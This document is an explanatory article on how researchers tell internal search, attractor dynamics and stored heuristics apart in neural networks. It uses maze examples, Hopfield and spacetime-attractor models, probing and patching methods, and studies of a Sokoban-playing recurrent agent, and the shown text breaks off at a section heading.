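# Telling internal search apart from attractor dynamics in neural networks

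## Search, settling and stored heuristics

Internal search and attractor dynamics are two explanations of how a trained neural network finds a good answer to a problem that seems to require planning. A neural network passes numbers, called activations, through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the weights in that arithmetic until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes the procedure the trained network uses to solve a puzzle, find a path or pick a chess move. The network may compare possible futures internally (search), its internal state may settle into a stable pattern that happens to encode a good answer (attractor dynamics), or it may have learned rules that lead straight from features of the puzzle to a move (stored heuristics). Which of these a network does is primarily a question about how networks compute, but it came from AI safety research, where people worried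 about mesa-optimisers (trained models that themselves run an optimisation process toward an internal objective).

Suppose the entrance to a small maze opens onto a fork. From the fork, the left corridor reaches the exit in four moves and the right corridor in six. In a second version, a wall fills the last square of the left corridor, so only the right one reaches the exit. A network receives a picture of the maze and outputs the move to make at the fork. The correct output is "left" for the open maze and "right" for the blocked one.

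### Search

Search is computation that represents several candidate answers or plans, evaluates them and selects among them. In the maze, the candidates are the two corridors. To trace either one without moving, the network needs a transition model, which is an internal representation of how an action changes the situation. For example, a step left from the fork leads to the first square of the left corridor, and a step into a wall causes no movement. Evaluation scores each candidate, for instance by whether it reaches the exit and in how many moves. Selection uses the scores to produce an output.

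Researchers differ on what counts as internal search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They leave open how the agent makes these predictions, because the network they studied has no explicit model of its world. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues are stricter, requiring that the system also explicitly represent the objective it uses to score candidates.

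Programmers have several standard ways to organise a search. Breadth-first search examines every square one move from the start, then every square two moves away, and so on, so the first route it completes is a shortest one. Depth-first search with backtracking follows one corridor as far as it goes and returns to the last fork when it meets a dead end. In the blocked maze, it might follow the left corridor to the wall, come back and try the right. Local search starts from a complete but possibly faulty answer, tries small changes and keeps those that improve the score.

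A trained network need not copy any of these, and its candidates need not be whole routes. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that people often search over a problem's constraints, such as the threats in a chess position, because there are far fewer constraints than possible solutions. An investigator who looks only for complete routes inside a network could therefore miss a search over something else, such as which walls matter.

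### Settling

Settling is repeated updating of a network's state until it reaches an attractor. Write z(t) for the latent state, the vector of internal activations that the network carries from one step to the next, and x for the input, here the picture of the maze. Every step applies the same function F:

z(t+1) = F(z(t), x)

A readout then decodes the state into an answer such as "left". A fixed point is a state z\* that the update leaves unchanged, so z\* = F(z\*, x). It may be stable, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, or unstable, like a ball balanced on top of a hill.

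An attractor is a state or set of states toward which nearby states move under repeated updating. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a set A as an attractor if it has a neighbourhood from which the distance to A always shrinks to zero as t grows. The set may be one stable fixed point or a cycle that the state goes round indefinitely. Some recurrent networks do oscillate, as *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) emphasises. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end at that attractor. Attractors and basins are defined for one input at a time, as the definitions in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) make explicit. A new wall in the maze changes the input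 x, so the attractors and basins may change too.

Whether a fixed point is stable depends on the Jacobian, J = ∂F/∂z, the matrix of derivatives of the update. Close to a fixed point, a small disturbance δ becomes roughly Jδ one step later. The eigenvalues of J are the factors by which disturbances grow or shrink along particular directions. If their largest absolute value (the spectral radius) is below 1, every small disturbance dies away and the fixed point is stable. A saddle point has some eigenvalues with absolute value above 1 and others below, so it attracts along some directions and repels along others.

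Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, offer an example with only two numbers in the state. They wrote it in continuous time; in steps of one tenth it becomes

z₁ ← z₁ + 0.1 (1 − z₁²) z₂
z₂ ← z₂ + 0.1 (z₁/2 − z₂)

The fixed points, where the corrections vanish, are (1, ½), (−1, −½) and (0, 0). At (1, ½) and (−1, −½) both eigenvalues of the Jacobian are 0.9, so these two points are attractors. At (0, 0) the eigenvalues are about 1.04 and 0.86, so it is a saddle. Suppose the readout translates (1, ½) as "right" and (−1, −½) as "left". A state that starts at (0.1, 0.1) ends at "right", one that starts at (−0.1, −0.1) ends at "left", and the boundary between the two basins runs through the saddle. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) reports the same layout in a Hopfield network, a classic model of memory that stores patterns as attractors,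 with saddles exactly on the basin boundaries.

Trained networks can acquire this structure without anyone designing it. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse could flip. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. As they gradually increased the strength of a pulse, the network's state came closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the next memory. The task involves no futures to compare, so this is one of the clearest cases in the literature of settling without search.

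An attractor that decodes to a wrong answer, such as "left" in the blocked maze, is a false attractor. Saddles can also produce wrong answers temporarily. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a maze in which a new wall closes one of two routes. In this account, the closed route can survive as a saddle, and the network's state may linger there, decoding to a dead end, before moving to the open route.

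### Stored heuristics

A stored heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the input to an answer without evaluating alternatives or future states. One rule solves both mazes: if there is a wall in the last square of the left corridor, output "right", otherwise output "left". A network that follows this rule does not represent a route. If the wall is one square closer to the fork, the rule sends the traveller into a dead end, unless the network has learned another rule for that case.

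A network with enough stored rules can handle a great many cases, so good play alone doesn't show that it is searching. NicholasKees and janus raise the possibility that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use only "a giant bag of heuristics". They also see a reason to expect search, since a short program that looks through the consequences of chess moves could replace a long book of memorised openings. But the short program needs more computation every time it runs, and a network has limited computation for each answer. Whether the advantage of a shorter program or the limit on computation matters more in a given network is an empirical question.

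### One network, two descriptions

Search describes an algorithm. Settling describes how a state moves. One network can fit both descriptions, and the maze shows how.

Suppose the latent state holds one number for each open square, and every number starts at zero. At each update, the exit stays at 0 and every other square becomes 1 plus the lowest number among its open neighbours. Correct distances to the exit spread outward from it, one square per update. The move at the fork is to the neighbouring square with the lower number.

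| Update | Open maze: left / right of the fork | Move | Blocked maze: left / right of the fork | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 / 3 | tie | 3 / 3 | tie |
| 4 | 3 / 4 | left | 4 / 4 | tie |
| 5 | 3 / 5 | left | 5 / 5 | tie |
| 6 | 3 / 5 | left | 6 / 5 | right |
| 7 | 3 / 5 | left | 7 / 5 | right |

After a few more updates the state reaches a fixed point, and it would reach the same one from any other starting numbers. This is settling in the full sense. It is also breadth-first search run backward from the exit, because the state holds values for both corridors at once, the neighbour relation serves as the transition model, and the lower number is chosen.

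The two-number system of Sussillo and Barak could produce the same moves by using a stored heuristic and then settling into an attractor. Suppose the input starts the system's state at (0.1, 0.1) when the left corridor contains a wall and at (−0.1, −0.1) when it does not. The state then settles at the correct answer for both mazes, although nothing in it represents a corridor or a distance.

Convergence alone is weak evidence of which algorithm a network is running. NicholasKees and janus quote the researcher Alex Flint's definition of optimisation, which describes a system that moves predictably from a broad basin toward a small set of target configurations. This is close to the definition of an attractor. They find it too loose for what happens inside a network, because an image classifier also narrows a huge range of pictures down to one label, and few people would call that search. A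 search also comes to rest when it finishes. In the puzzle solvers of *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), the motion of the latent state drops sharply once the puzzle is solved, as it would with either search or attractor dynamics.

Real networks can be just as ambiguous. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports on a recurrent model that follows chains of links. Altering a link near the start of a chain began to affect the output at early steps, while altering deeper links mattered only at later steps. This fits a "soft" forward search that follows one link per step. But the model's accuracy held up whether it ran for five, six or seven steps, as a settled state would produce.

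The question is therefore whether the network represents alternatives, evaluates them and rejects some, or whether one trajectory simply comes to rest. Counting trajectories will not answer it. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) observes that deterministic looped models follow only one trajectory per run, which limits how far they can explore other solutions, and that some newer variants add noise and choose among the resulting candidates. That choice is a search, but designers built it around the network. A single trajectory may also carry several candidates at once, as the distance numbers do.

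### Fixed-depth and looped networks

An attractor is defined by what happens when a step is repeated many times, and many networks never repeat a step. An ordinary transformer has a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. The state after layer 1 is z(1) = F₁(x), the state after layer 2 is z(2) = F₂(z(1)), and so on up to the last layer, which produces the output. The computation ends there, so it has no long-run behaviour for an attractor to describe. States that start apart may move closer together from layer to layer, and picturing this as settling can be useful, but the word fits only loosely.

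Fixed depth also limits search. NicholasKees and janus note that a transformer has a hard cap on the number of serial steps behind each prediction. Because its layers do not share weights, it must also learn a subroutine separately in each layer that needs it. If each layer performed one round of the distance update, five layers would solve the open maze, which takes four rounds, but not the blocked one, which takes six. When a language model writes out its reasoning, each new word becomes part of the next input, so the model and its text together form a loop, which the layers alone do not.

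A recurrent network updates its state at each step using the same weights. A looped network repeatedly applies the same block of weights to its latent state, often adding the original input again at each pass. Both can run for longer than they did in training, so an investigator can check whether the state settles. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models on 256 school mathematics problems and took the state after 128 loops as an approximate fixed point. Three of the models approached it quickly, but the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

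A stable state can still give a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues found that Ouro solved 75% of the problems in the same mathematics benchmark after four loops and 58% after eight. They also trained small looped networks on addition and varied where the network rescales its activations. The state grew without bound in one arrangement, while in the other it stayed bounded but settled into states that gave poor answers.

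### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers have to read and alter a network's activations to find out whether it represents alternatives. A linear probe is a classifier trained to read a concept from the activations g. It computes a score w_k · g for each class k of the concept and picks the class with the highest score, using vectors w_k learned from labelled examples. In the maze, researchers might train a probe to read the length of the right corridor from the activations of a network that is about to output "left". Success would show that the activations contain information about the rejected route.

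A successful probe would show only that the information is present in the network. Probing has found many kinds of information inside networks, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from it in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Probes on the chess program AlphaZero can predict "king safety", for example, but NicholasKees and janus object that such a probe may be picking up something correlated with it, like the number of pieces on the board. The probe may also compute the answer itself. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews evidence that probes can extract a good deal even from random features and can memorise their training data, and describes control tasks that only a memorising probe could solve. Bush and colleagues guard against this by training a second set of probes on the raw picture of the puzzle. If those do much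 worse, the network has computed something that is not directly available in the picture. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot read, as *Excess Separability* (2026) explains.

Activation patching tests for causes. It replaces part of the activations in one run with those from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for the maze would go like this:

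1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, here the open and the blocked maze.
2. Run the network on the blocked maze and save its activations.
3. Run it on the open maze, but overwrite one chosen component with the value saved from the blocked maze.
4. See whether the output moves from "left" toward "right", and repeat for other components.

Patching activations from a run with the behaviour of interest into a run without it shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction shows which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show that the two methods can identify different activations. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, and corrupting A alone does not break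 it.

Ablation removes or zeroes a component to see what the network can no longer do. A milder form replaces the component's output with its average value. Ablation is less precise than patching because it removes all the information a component carries, including information unrelated to the maze. It is also more likely to push the network into states that never occur in normal use. Ablation can understate a component's importance because, in some language models, backup components take over when researchers disable the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

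A successful patch can also mislead. It shows that a component is enough to change the output, but not whether other components would do equally well, a limitation that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sets out formally. The patch may even work through a route that the network does not normally use, in which case the experiment has not found the mechanism that produced the original answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a counterexample in which a component has no connection to the output, but the patch passes a signal from it to another component that is normally dormant.

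## Theory: when settling can do the work of search

Since the 1980s, researchers have designed networks that solve problems by settling, including problems that programmers would normally give to a search algorithm. Because the designers chose every connection, we know how these networks work and can use them to see which parts of a search settling can carry out and which must happen elsewhere.

### Energy that never rises

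The physicist John Hopfield introduced the best-known design in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). In its simplest form, each unit i has a state s_i of +1 or −1, and a connection of weight w_ij links units i and j. A positive weight favours agreement between the two units and a negative weight favours disagreement. Every state of the network has an energy:

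E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

The sum runs over every i and every j, which counts each pair twice, and the ½ corrects for that.

An update picks one unit, adds up its input h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j, and sets the unit to +1 if the input is positive or −1 if it is negative. An input of zero changes nothing. Suppose that the weights are symmetric (w_ij = w_ji) and that no unit connects to itself. The terms of E that involve unit i then add up to −s_i h_i, so if the unit changes by Δs_i, the energy changes by

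ΔE = −h_i Δs_i

A unit flips only toward the sign of its input, so Δs_i and h_i have the same sign and each flip lowers the energy. A network of n units has only 2ⁿ states, so the energy cannot fall forever, and the network settles in a state whose energy no single flip can lower.

The proof needs both symmetric weights and one-at-a-time updates. If two units joined by a weight of +1 start in the state (+1, −1) and update at the same moment, each copies the other, and the network alternates between (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) indefinitely. If they update one at a time, the first to update flips to match the other, and the network stops changing. But if the weights are asymmetric, so that unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1, the network cycles through four states even with one-at-a-time updates. Ordinary training does not make weights symmetric, so Hopfield's guarantee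 does not apply to most trained networks, and researchers have to measure whether those networks settle.

Each update in a Hopfield network is a step of local search, in effect comparing two states that differ only in unit i. The sign of h_i shows which state has the lower energy, and the update keeps that one. However, no unit computes E. The objective is spread over the weights, so it is debatable whether the network represents it explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser.

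### Settling on a tour

Hopfield and David Tank applied the idea to the travelling salesman problem in *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems* (1985). The problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of n cities once. Their network has n² units, one for each combination of a city and a position in the tour, so an active unit might mean "city P comes third". When every unit is either on (1) or off (0), their energy amounts to

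E = A × (pairs of positions that hold the same city)
 + B × (pairs of cities that share a position)
 + C/2 × (number of active units − n)²
 + D × (total distance between cities in neighbouring positions)

The terms weighted by A, B and C are penalties, and all three are zero for a valid tour. The energy of a valid tour is therefore D times its length, and with large enough penalties the state of lowest energy is the shortest tour. When the formula is multiplied out, it contains only products of two units, terms with a single unit, and a constant. This is Hopfield's energy with a fixed input added to each unit, so the designer can get the weights directly from the formula's coefficients.

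In the actual network, units took any value between 0 and 1 and changed smoothly, so an early state could blend many tours. There are 181,440 possible tours of ten cities. Hopfield and Tank reported that 16 of 20 random starts ended in a valid tour, and that about half of the runs found one of the two shortest. When Wilson and Pawley (1988) tried to reproduce this, most of their runs produced no valid tour.

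A four-city example shows how such a network can stop at a poor tour. Cities P, Q, R and S lie in order around the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The tour P–Q–R–S has length 4, while P–R–Q–S crosses the square twice and has length 4.83. Suppose the units are on/off, A = B = C = 10 and D = 1, and the network starts from the longer tour. Reaching the shorter one requires swapping Q and R, which changes four units. Switching off any one unit removes 2.41 of distance but adds a penalty of 5, so the energy rises from 4.83 to 7.41. Switching on any extra unit adds at least 25. Since changing any single unit raises the energy, the network stays at the longer tour.

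Smaller penalties would lower these barriers, but then an invalid tour might have the lowest energy. A conventional local search avoids this problem by treating the swap of two cities as one move. It can also restart from another tour and remember the best one so far. Hopfield and Tank's network keeps no such record. It does the same job as a local search that runs once and stops at the first tour it cannot improve.

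### Two routes in competition

Settling can also choose between options when the energy does not score them. Let a and b be the activities of two units that stand for the left and right routes through a maze. Each suppresses the other by half its own activity, and both update together:

a ← max(0, a − 0.5b)
b ← max(0, b − 0.5a)

Starting from (1.0, 0.9), the network moves to (0.55, 0.40), then (0.35, 0.125), then (0.2875, 0), where it stays. While both units are active, each update halves their sum and multiplies their difference by 1.5, so the unit that starts slightly higher ends up as the only active one. This is winner-take-all competition, in which options inhibit each other until only the strongest is active. Researchers have found a mechanism of this kind in a trained network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

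Every state (a, 0) or (0, b) is a fixed point, so the fixed points form two lines that meet at (0, 0) instead of being isolated. Where a has won, the Jacobian has eigenvalues 0 and 1. Because of the 0 eigenvalue, a little activity in b disappears in one step. Because of the 1, a disturbance along the line neither grows nor shrinks, so a state nudged from 0.2875 to 0.30 stays at 0.30. The line as a whole attracts nearby states, but no single point on it attracts its neighbours along the line.

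The final position on the line also shows how close the contest was. From a start at (1.0, 0.5), the winner's activity a settles at 0.75, while from (1.0, 0.99) it settles at about 0.07. An investigator who recorded only which unit won would miss this.

The network certainly settled, but whether it also compared two routes depends on where the starting values of 1.0 and 0.9 came from. Written in Hopfield's form, the competition has a weight of −0.5 between the units and an energy of 0.5ab. That energy is zero on both lines, a = 0 and b = 0, so it does not favour the better route, and the network's only information about route quality is in its starting state. If an earlier stage traced each route to the exit and scored it by length, the whole system is searching and the competition is its selection step. If the earlier stage only detected a wall, the system is using a stored heuristic, as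 Sussillo and Barak's two-number system could. The updates are identical in both cases, so studying them alone cannot show whether the system searched.

### The spacetime attractor

In a more ambitious design, the network evaluates whole routes as part of settling. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this design as an account of how animals plan. It starts from recordings of mice and monkeys carrying out a sequence of actions. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, a separate group of neurons represents each step, and all the groups are active at once.

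Their "spacetime attractor" has one unit for each place at each future time. The unit for place i at delay δ is active if the plan is to be at i after δ moves. Two units excite each other if their places are one move apart and their times are one step apart. Units for different places at the same time compete, because their activities must add up to 1. The connections contain the transition model, and a missing connection represents a wall. The input gives the current location and the reward available at each place at each future time.

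Each unit has a potential z, and its activity is r = e^z. At every update, z changes by

Δz(δ, i) = (1/τ) × [−z(δ, i) + βR(δ, i) + log(before) + log(after)]

Here R is the reward, β sets how strongly reward counts, and τ sets the speed. "Before" is the total activity, at time δ − 1, of the places from which one move leads to i. "After" is the total activity, at time δ + 1, of the places that one move from i can reach. The network then rescales the activities at each time so that they add up to 1. At a fixed point,

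r(δ, i) ∝ e^{βR(δ, i)} × before × after

The factors multiply, so if the traveller cannot reach a place in time, or if the place leads nowhere useful, one factor is close to zero and the unit for that place becomes inactive.

A case with two moves shows how this comes to compare whole routes. Going left earns 0.5 and then −0.8, a total of −0.3. Going right earns −0.1 and then 0.9, a total of 0.8. With the settings that Jensen and colleagues used (β = 9, τ = 50), equal activities at the start and no noise, the equations give:

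| Update | After one move: left / right | After two moves: left / right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| 18 | 71% / 29% | 1% / 99% |
| 50 | 39% / 61% | under 1% / over 99% |
| 100 | 1% / 99% | under 1% / over 99% |

The network first favors left, where the immediate reward is higher. For a while its plan is impossible because it combines a first move to the left with a second place that only the right route reaches. Support from the second time step then shifts the first time step to the right. The sum of the log ratios of right to left at the two time steps rises by 1.1β/τ at every update, and 1.1 is exactly the difference between the routes' total rewards. This difference determines which route wins, although no unit represents either total.

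In Jensen and colleagues' simulations with several equally good routes, the alternatives competed until one remained, and different runs settled on different routes. When one route was shorter, the network reliably settled on it because the shorter route had the larger basin of attraction. But when they started the network close to the longer route, it stayed there, so it can settle on a worse answer, as Hopfield and Tank's network can.

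Jensen and colleagues contrast their design with search, by which they mean simulating one path after another. The spacetime attractor does qualify as search under the broader definition of representing, evaluating and selecting among candidates. It represents the candidates in an unusual way, because its state encodes how likely each place is at each time, and only the connections determine which places belong to the same route. A probe trained to read out complete alternative routes could therefore fail even while the network was evaluating several of them.

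One precedent for this idea is *Recurrent Spiking Networks Solve Planning Tasks*, in which Rueckert, Kappel and colleagues (2016) built a network of spiking neurons. The network's random firing follows the possible movements in a task, while a learned input steers the firing toward rewarding paths. They tested the network on a robot arm that had to reach around obstacles. Learning in their model is guaranteed to converge, but only to a local optimum.

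### What trained networks learned

A designed network proves that settling can do the work of search, but not that training will produce such a network. Jensen and colleagues therefore trained ordinary recurrent networks of 800 units on mazes with 16 squares. In the hardest task, every square had a new random reward between −1 and +1 at each time step, and the network had six moves to collect as much reward as possible. Training rewarded only the correct next move, without requiring the network to represent anything further ahead, and penalised high activity and large weights.

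Linear probes could decode the network's future locations from its activations, even for starting squares absent from their training data. A probe that predicted the location two moves ahead at one moment also worked at other moments, as it would if the plan shifted forward by one step after each move.

The researchers then estimated how strongly the representation of each square at one time step drives the representation of each square at the next. The estimated connections had a correlation of 0.91 with the map of which squares adjoin in the maze, compared with 0.72 for the maps of other mazes. A high correlation with the other mazes is expected, since all of the mazes were small grids with many connections in common. The difference between the two correlations indicates that the weights had captured a particular maze.

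Jensen and colleagues tested the dynamics by giving the trained network one route with high rewards and another with slightly lower ones. It settled on the better route. Weak stimulation of one square on the other route had no effect, but strong stimulation switched the entire plan to that route, including time steps that had not been stimulated. When the stimulation ended, the trained network returned to the better route, while the designed network stayed on the poorer one. Jensen and colleagues infer that the trained network has a single stable fixed point for a given input. If so, its alternatives are present as activity that the network suppresses as it settles to that point, rather than as separate basins of attraction. Similarly, the distances for both corridors of a maze converge to one final table.

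Networks trained on easier tasks, with a fixed or moving goal, did not reliably learn explicit representations of the future, and they failed when transferred to the random rewards. They also needed less activity and smaller weights. In these experiments, planning by settling appeared when the task was varied enough that these less demanding solutions no longer worked. Networks with fewer than about 300 units neither learned the representation nor solved the task.

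A network with a fixed map in its weights can still plan when walls move. Jensen and colleagues trained further networks on mazes whose walls changed on every trial, with the walls as an extra input. These networks represented future moves between squares, and the input for a wall inhibited exactly the moves through that wall. Blocking a corridor therefore removes the moves through it from the plan without changing the weights.

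### Is it an attractor, and does it plan?

The journal eLife published two reviews of the first version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*. One reviewer doubted that the spacetime attractor is an attractor network, because the trained networks ran for only a few time steps. In the neuroscience literature, an attractor network sustains a pattern through its own connections over long periods. The other reviewer asked whether the plans would persist without continuous external input.

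In the revised paper, Jensen and colleagues state that the fixed points depend on sustained input. When they switched the reward off after the network had settled, the plan dissolved into diffuse activity around the current location. They contrast this with ring attractors, networks that track which way an animal is facing and can hold any one of a circle of stable patterns. The dispute is partly about how to define "attractor". If attractors are defined separately for each input, as is usual for networks that receive a puzzle, the need for sustained input is not an objection. The short runs are a stronger objection to the claim that the trained networks have attractors, because the evidence for that claim is that the networks recover from disturbances, and researchers tested this over a limited number of steps.

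Both reviewers also questioned the reward input. The first suspected that it already contains most of the planning, so the network may only be processing a sequence worked out elsewhere. Jensen and colleagues reply in the revision that they study how to compute a route once the rewards are known, and that the rewards could come from many sources. For example, a chess player knows what checkmate looks like, and an instruction can set a goal directly. They suggest that other brain regions or another spacetime attractor might supply the signal.

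This objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. With random rewards, the input gives the reward at each square at each moment, but no route. The network has to find the best legal sequence of moves, and the trained networks' choices followed long-term value more closely than immediate reward. In the moving-goal task, the input gives the goal's future positions, so the network doesn't have to predict them. In their longest tests, on mazes of 100 squares, Jensen and colleagues supplied reward only from the first moment at which the goal was reachable. The input therefore included the distance to the goal, which a breadth-first search would have to discover. With that help and no noise, the network reliably planned 15 moves and sometimes 30. Without that help, a common failure was a plan that jumped straight from the start to the goal.

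The second reviewer also raised the concern that recurrent networks trained on fixed-length tasks may develop some representation of time whatever algorithm they use. The best answer is the match between the weights and the map of the maze, because a representation of time alone would not produce it.

### Two definitions of optimisation

Whether this kind of settling counts as optimisation depends on whether the term refers to what a system does or how it does it. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation by what a system does. It is the source of the definition that NicholasKees and janus found too loose, which is predictable movement from a broad basin toward a small set of targets. The full definition also requires the movement to continue despite disturbances along the way, and it treats the optimiser and what it changes as one system. Flint equates such a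 system with a dynamical system that has one or more attractors.

Some settling therefore counts as optimisation under Flint's definition, whether or not the network compares alternatives. Hopfield and Tank's network qualifies when it reaches valid tours from a wide range of starting states. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory also qualifies because it returns to a stored pattern after a small disturbance, although its task requires no planning. The two-route competition qualifies if the target is "only one route active", but not if the target is an exact level of activity. In the stimulation experiment, the trained planner was a more robust optimiser than the designed one because only the trained planner returned to the better route.

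A search, however, can fail Flint's test. Suppose a chess program stores the best move it has found so far, and a fault overwrites that entry just before the program finishes. The program plays the wrong move because nothing corrects the error. Robust convergence and search overlap, but neither implies the other. A false attractor also passes the test, because the target need not be a correct answer. The definition requires a process that unfolds over time, so it barely applies to a formula that gives the answer in one step.

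The alignment researcher Abram Demski draws a different distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. That definition covers only systems that search internally, and Demski calls this kind of search selection. A selection process can try any option, gets direct feedback on the option's quality, and is judged only by its final output. Simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a candidate answer and scores the result, is a standard example. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows one path through the world and cannot undo a bad turn. A thermostat controls without selecting. A chess program does both, because it considers many moves before making one, and each move it makes counts.

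For Demski, the most basic form of selection is a filter that rejects some options and accepts others. The two-route competition fits that description if the two units really stand for options. The spacetime attractor fits less well. It compares many routes, but never produces them one by one or gives each a separate score. From outside, its state follows a single path to rest, like a controller steering toward a target. Demski allows for such mixtures, since even an ordinary search has to control where it looks next. He draws no formal boundary between selection and control, and ends by suggesting that they may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

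The distinction between selection and control still changes what counts as evidence. Demski observes that selection is a claim about what happens inside a system, while control concerns how effectively it acts. Watching a network reach good answers and recover from disturbances can show that it controls something, but showing that it selects requires finding the options and their evaluation in the activations or the weights.

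Readers of Demski's essay disagreed about whether a system that searches internally must also be an optimiser in Flint's sense. One thought it must, but another replied that the system searches using its own model of the world, which may be wrong. For example, a planner with an outdated map can compare every corridor on it correctly and still choose one that is blocked by a new wall.

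## Decoding and altering the plans of a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Two research groups have looked inside the same kind of Sokoban-playing network for plans and for evaluation of those plans. Both found plans that steer the network's moves, but they disagree about whether it searches.

### The game and the agent

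The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by stepping into it. It cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares. The player earns 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses a fraction of a point with every move.

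*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network trained to play Sokoban. The version that most later work examines has three recurrent layers. Each layer's state is a grid matching the board, with 32 numbers per square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours with a summary of the whole board. The three layers update in turn, and the last feeds back into the first. The network runs three of these rounds, called ticks, before each move and carries its state over to the next move.

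The DRC is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it neither a component that predicts the results of moves nor a search procedure. Training only adjusted the weights to earn more reward, so any transition model in the network must have been learned. While the player stands still, the board does not change, and every tick applies the same update to the latent state. The DRC can therefore settle in the strict sense.

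### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist" approach, defining planning by an agent's behaviour rather than its mechanism. They said a planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from limited data, and do better with more time to think. The DRC solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in model of the game. When they raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

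To test the third property, they held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the DRC's success by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, defined as those a smaller DRC had failed ten times. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped state did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and measured a gain of 4.7% from six such thinking steps. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

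They also noticed that the agent often walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, although each move costs reward. They counted 13,702 of these cycles in medium levels, and most began within the first five moves. Several experiments suggest that the pacing gives the network time to compute:

- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
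- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- They retrained the network with an option to stand still that cost less than moving. The cheaper the option, the more often the agent used it, while the total time spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant.

None of this separates search from settling, because both can benefit from more time. A search can examine more candidates, and a settling network can get closer to its attractor. In the blocked maze, for example, an agent that had to move before the sixth update would have been guessing, because the distance numbers did not yet contain an answer. Training would favour pacing in either case, because pacing delays irreversible pushes until the network's state is more reliable. Even stored heuristics could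 benefit from extra ticks if one rule's output is the next rule's input.

Some details count against the simplest versions of both accounts. The number of thinking steps the DRC needed to solve a level had little relation to the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The DRC's success rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and with 32 or more it failed one level that it had solved with fewer. Neither a search that kept its best plan nor a network that had settled into a correct attractor would lose a solution this way.

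### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues looked inside their DRC, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels, in three steps that matched their three conditions for planning (forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them). First they used linear probes to look for concepts that a plan could consist of. Then they watched how the decoded plan developed, and finally they altered it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

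They probed every square of the board for two concepts: the direction in which the player will move when it next steps onto the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the correct labels by recording the agent's behaviour to the end of each level. A probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, so it has just 160 weights and little capacity to work out a route itself.

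Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both misses and false alarms. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on each of the four directions. A baseline probe given only the contents of the same square on the board scored 0 on three directions and 0.31 on the fourth. Given the eight surrounding squares as well, the baseline scored only 0.40 to 0.42. The network has therefore computed this information itself, but the comparison does not show how.

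The researchers also tested whether the plan might instead be a list of the actions to take at each of the next ten steps. Probes for these actions did only a little better than their baselines, even with access to a whole layer. The decoded plan is therefore more like a map with arrows than a timetable such as the spacetime attractor's.

This format limits what the probes can reveal about search. A probe outputs only the highest-scoring direction for each square, so if the state also held a weaker direction for a competing route through the same square, the decoded map would not show it.

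### How the plan develops

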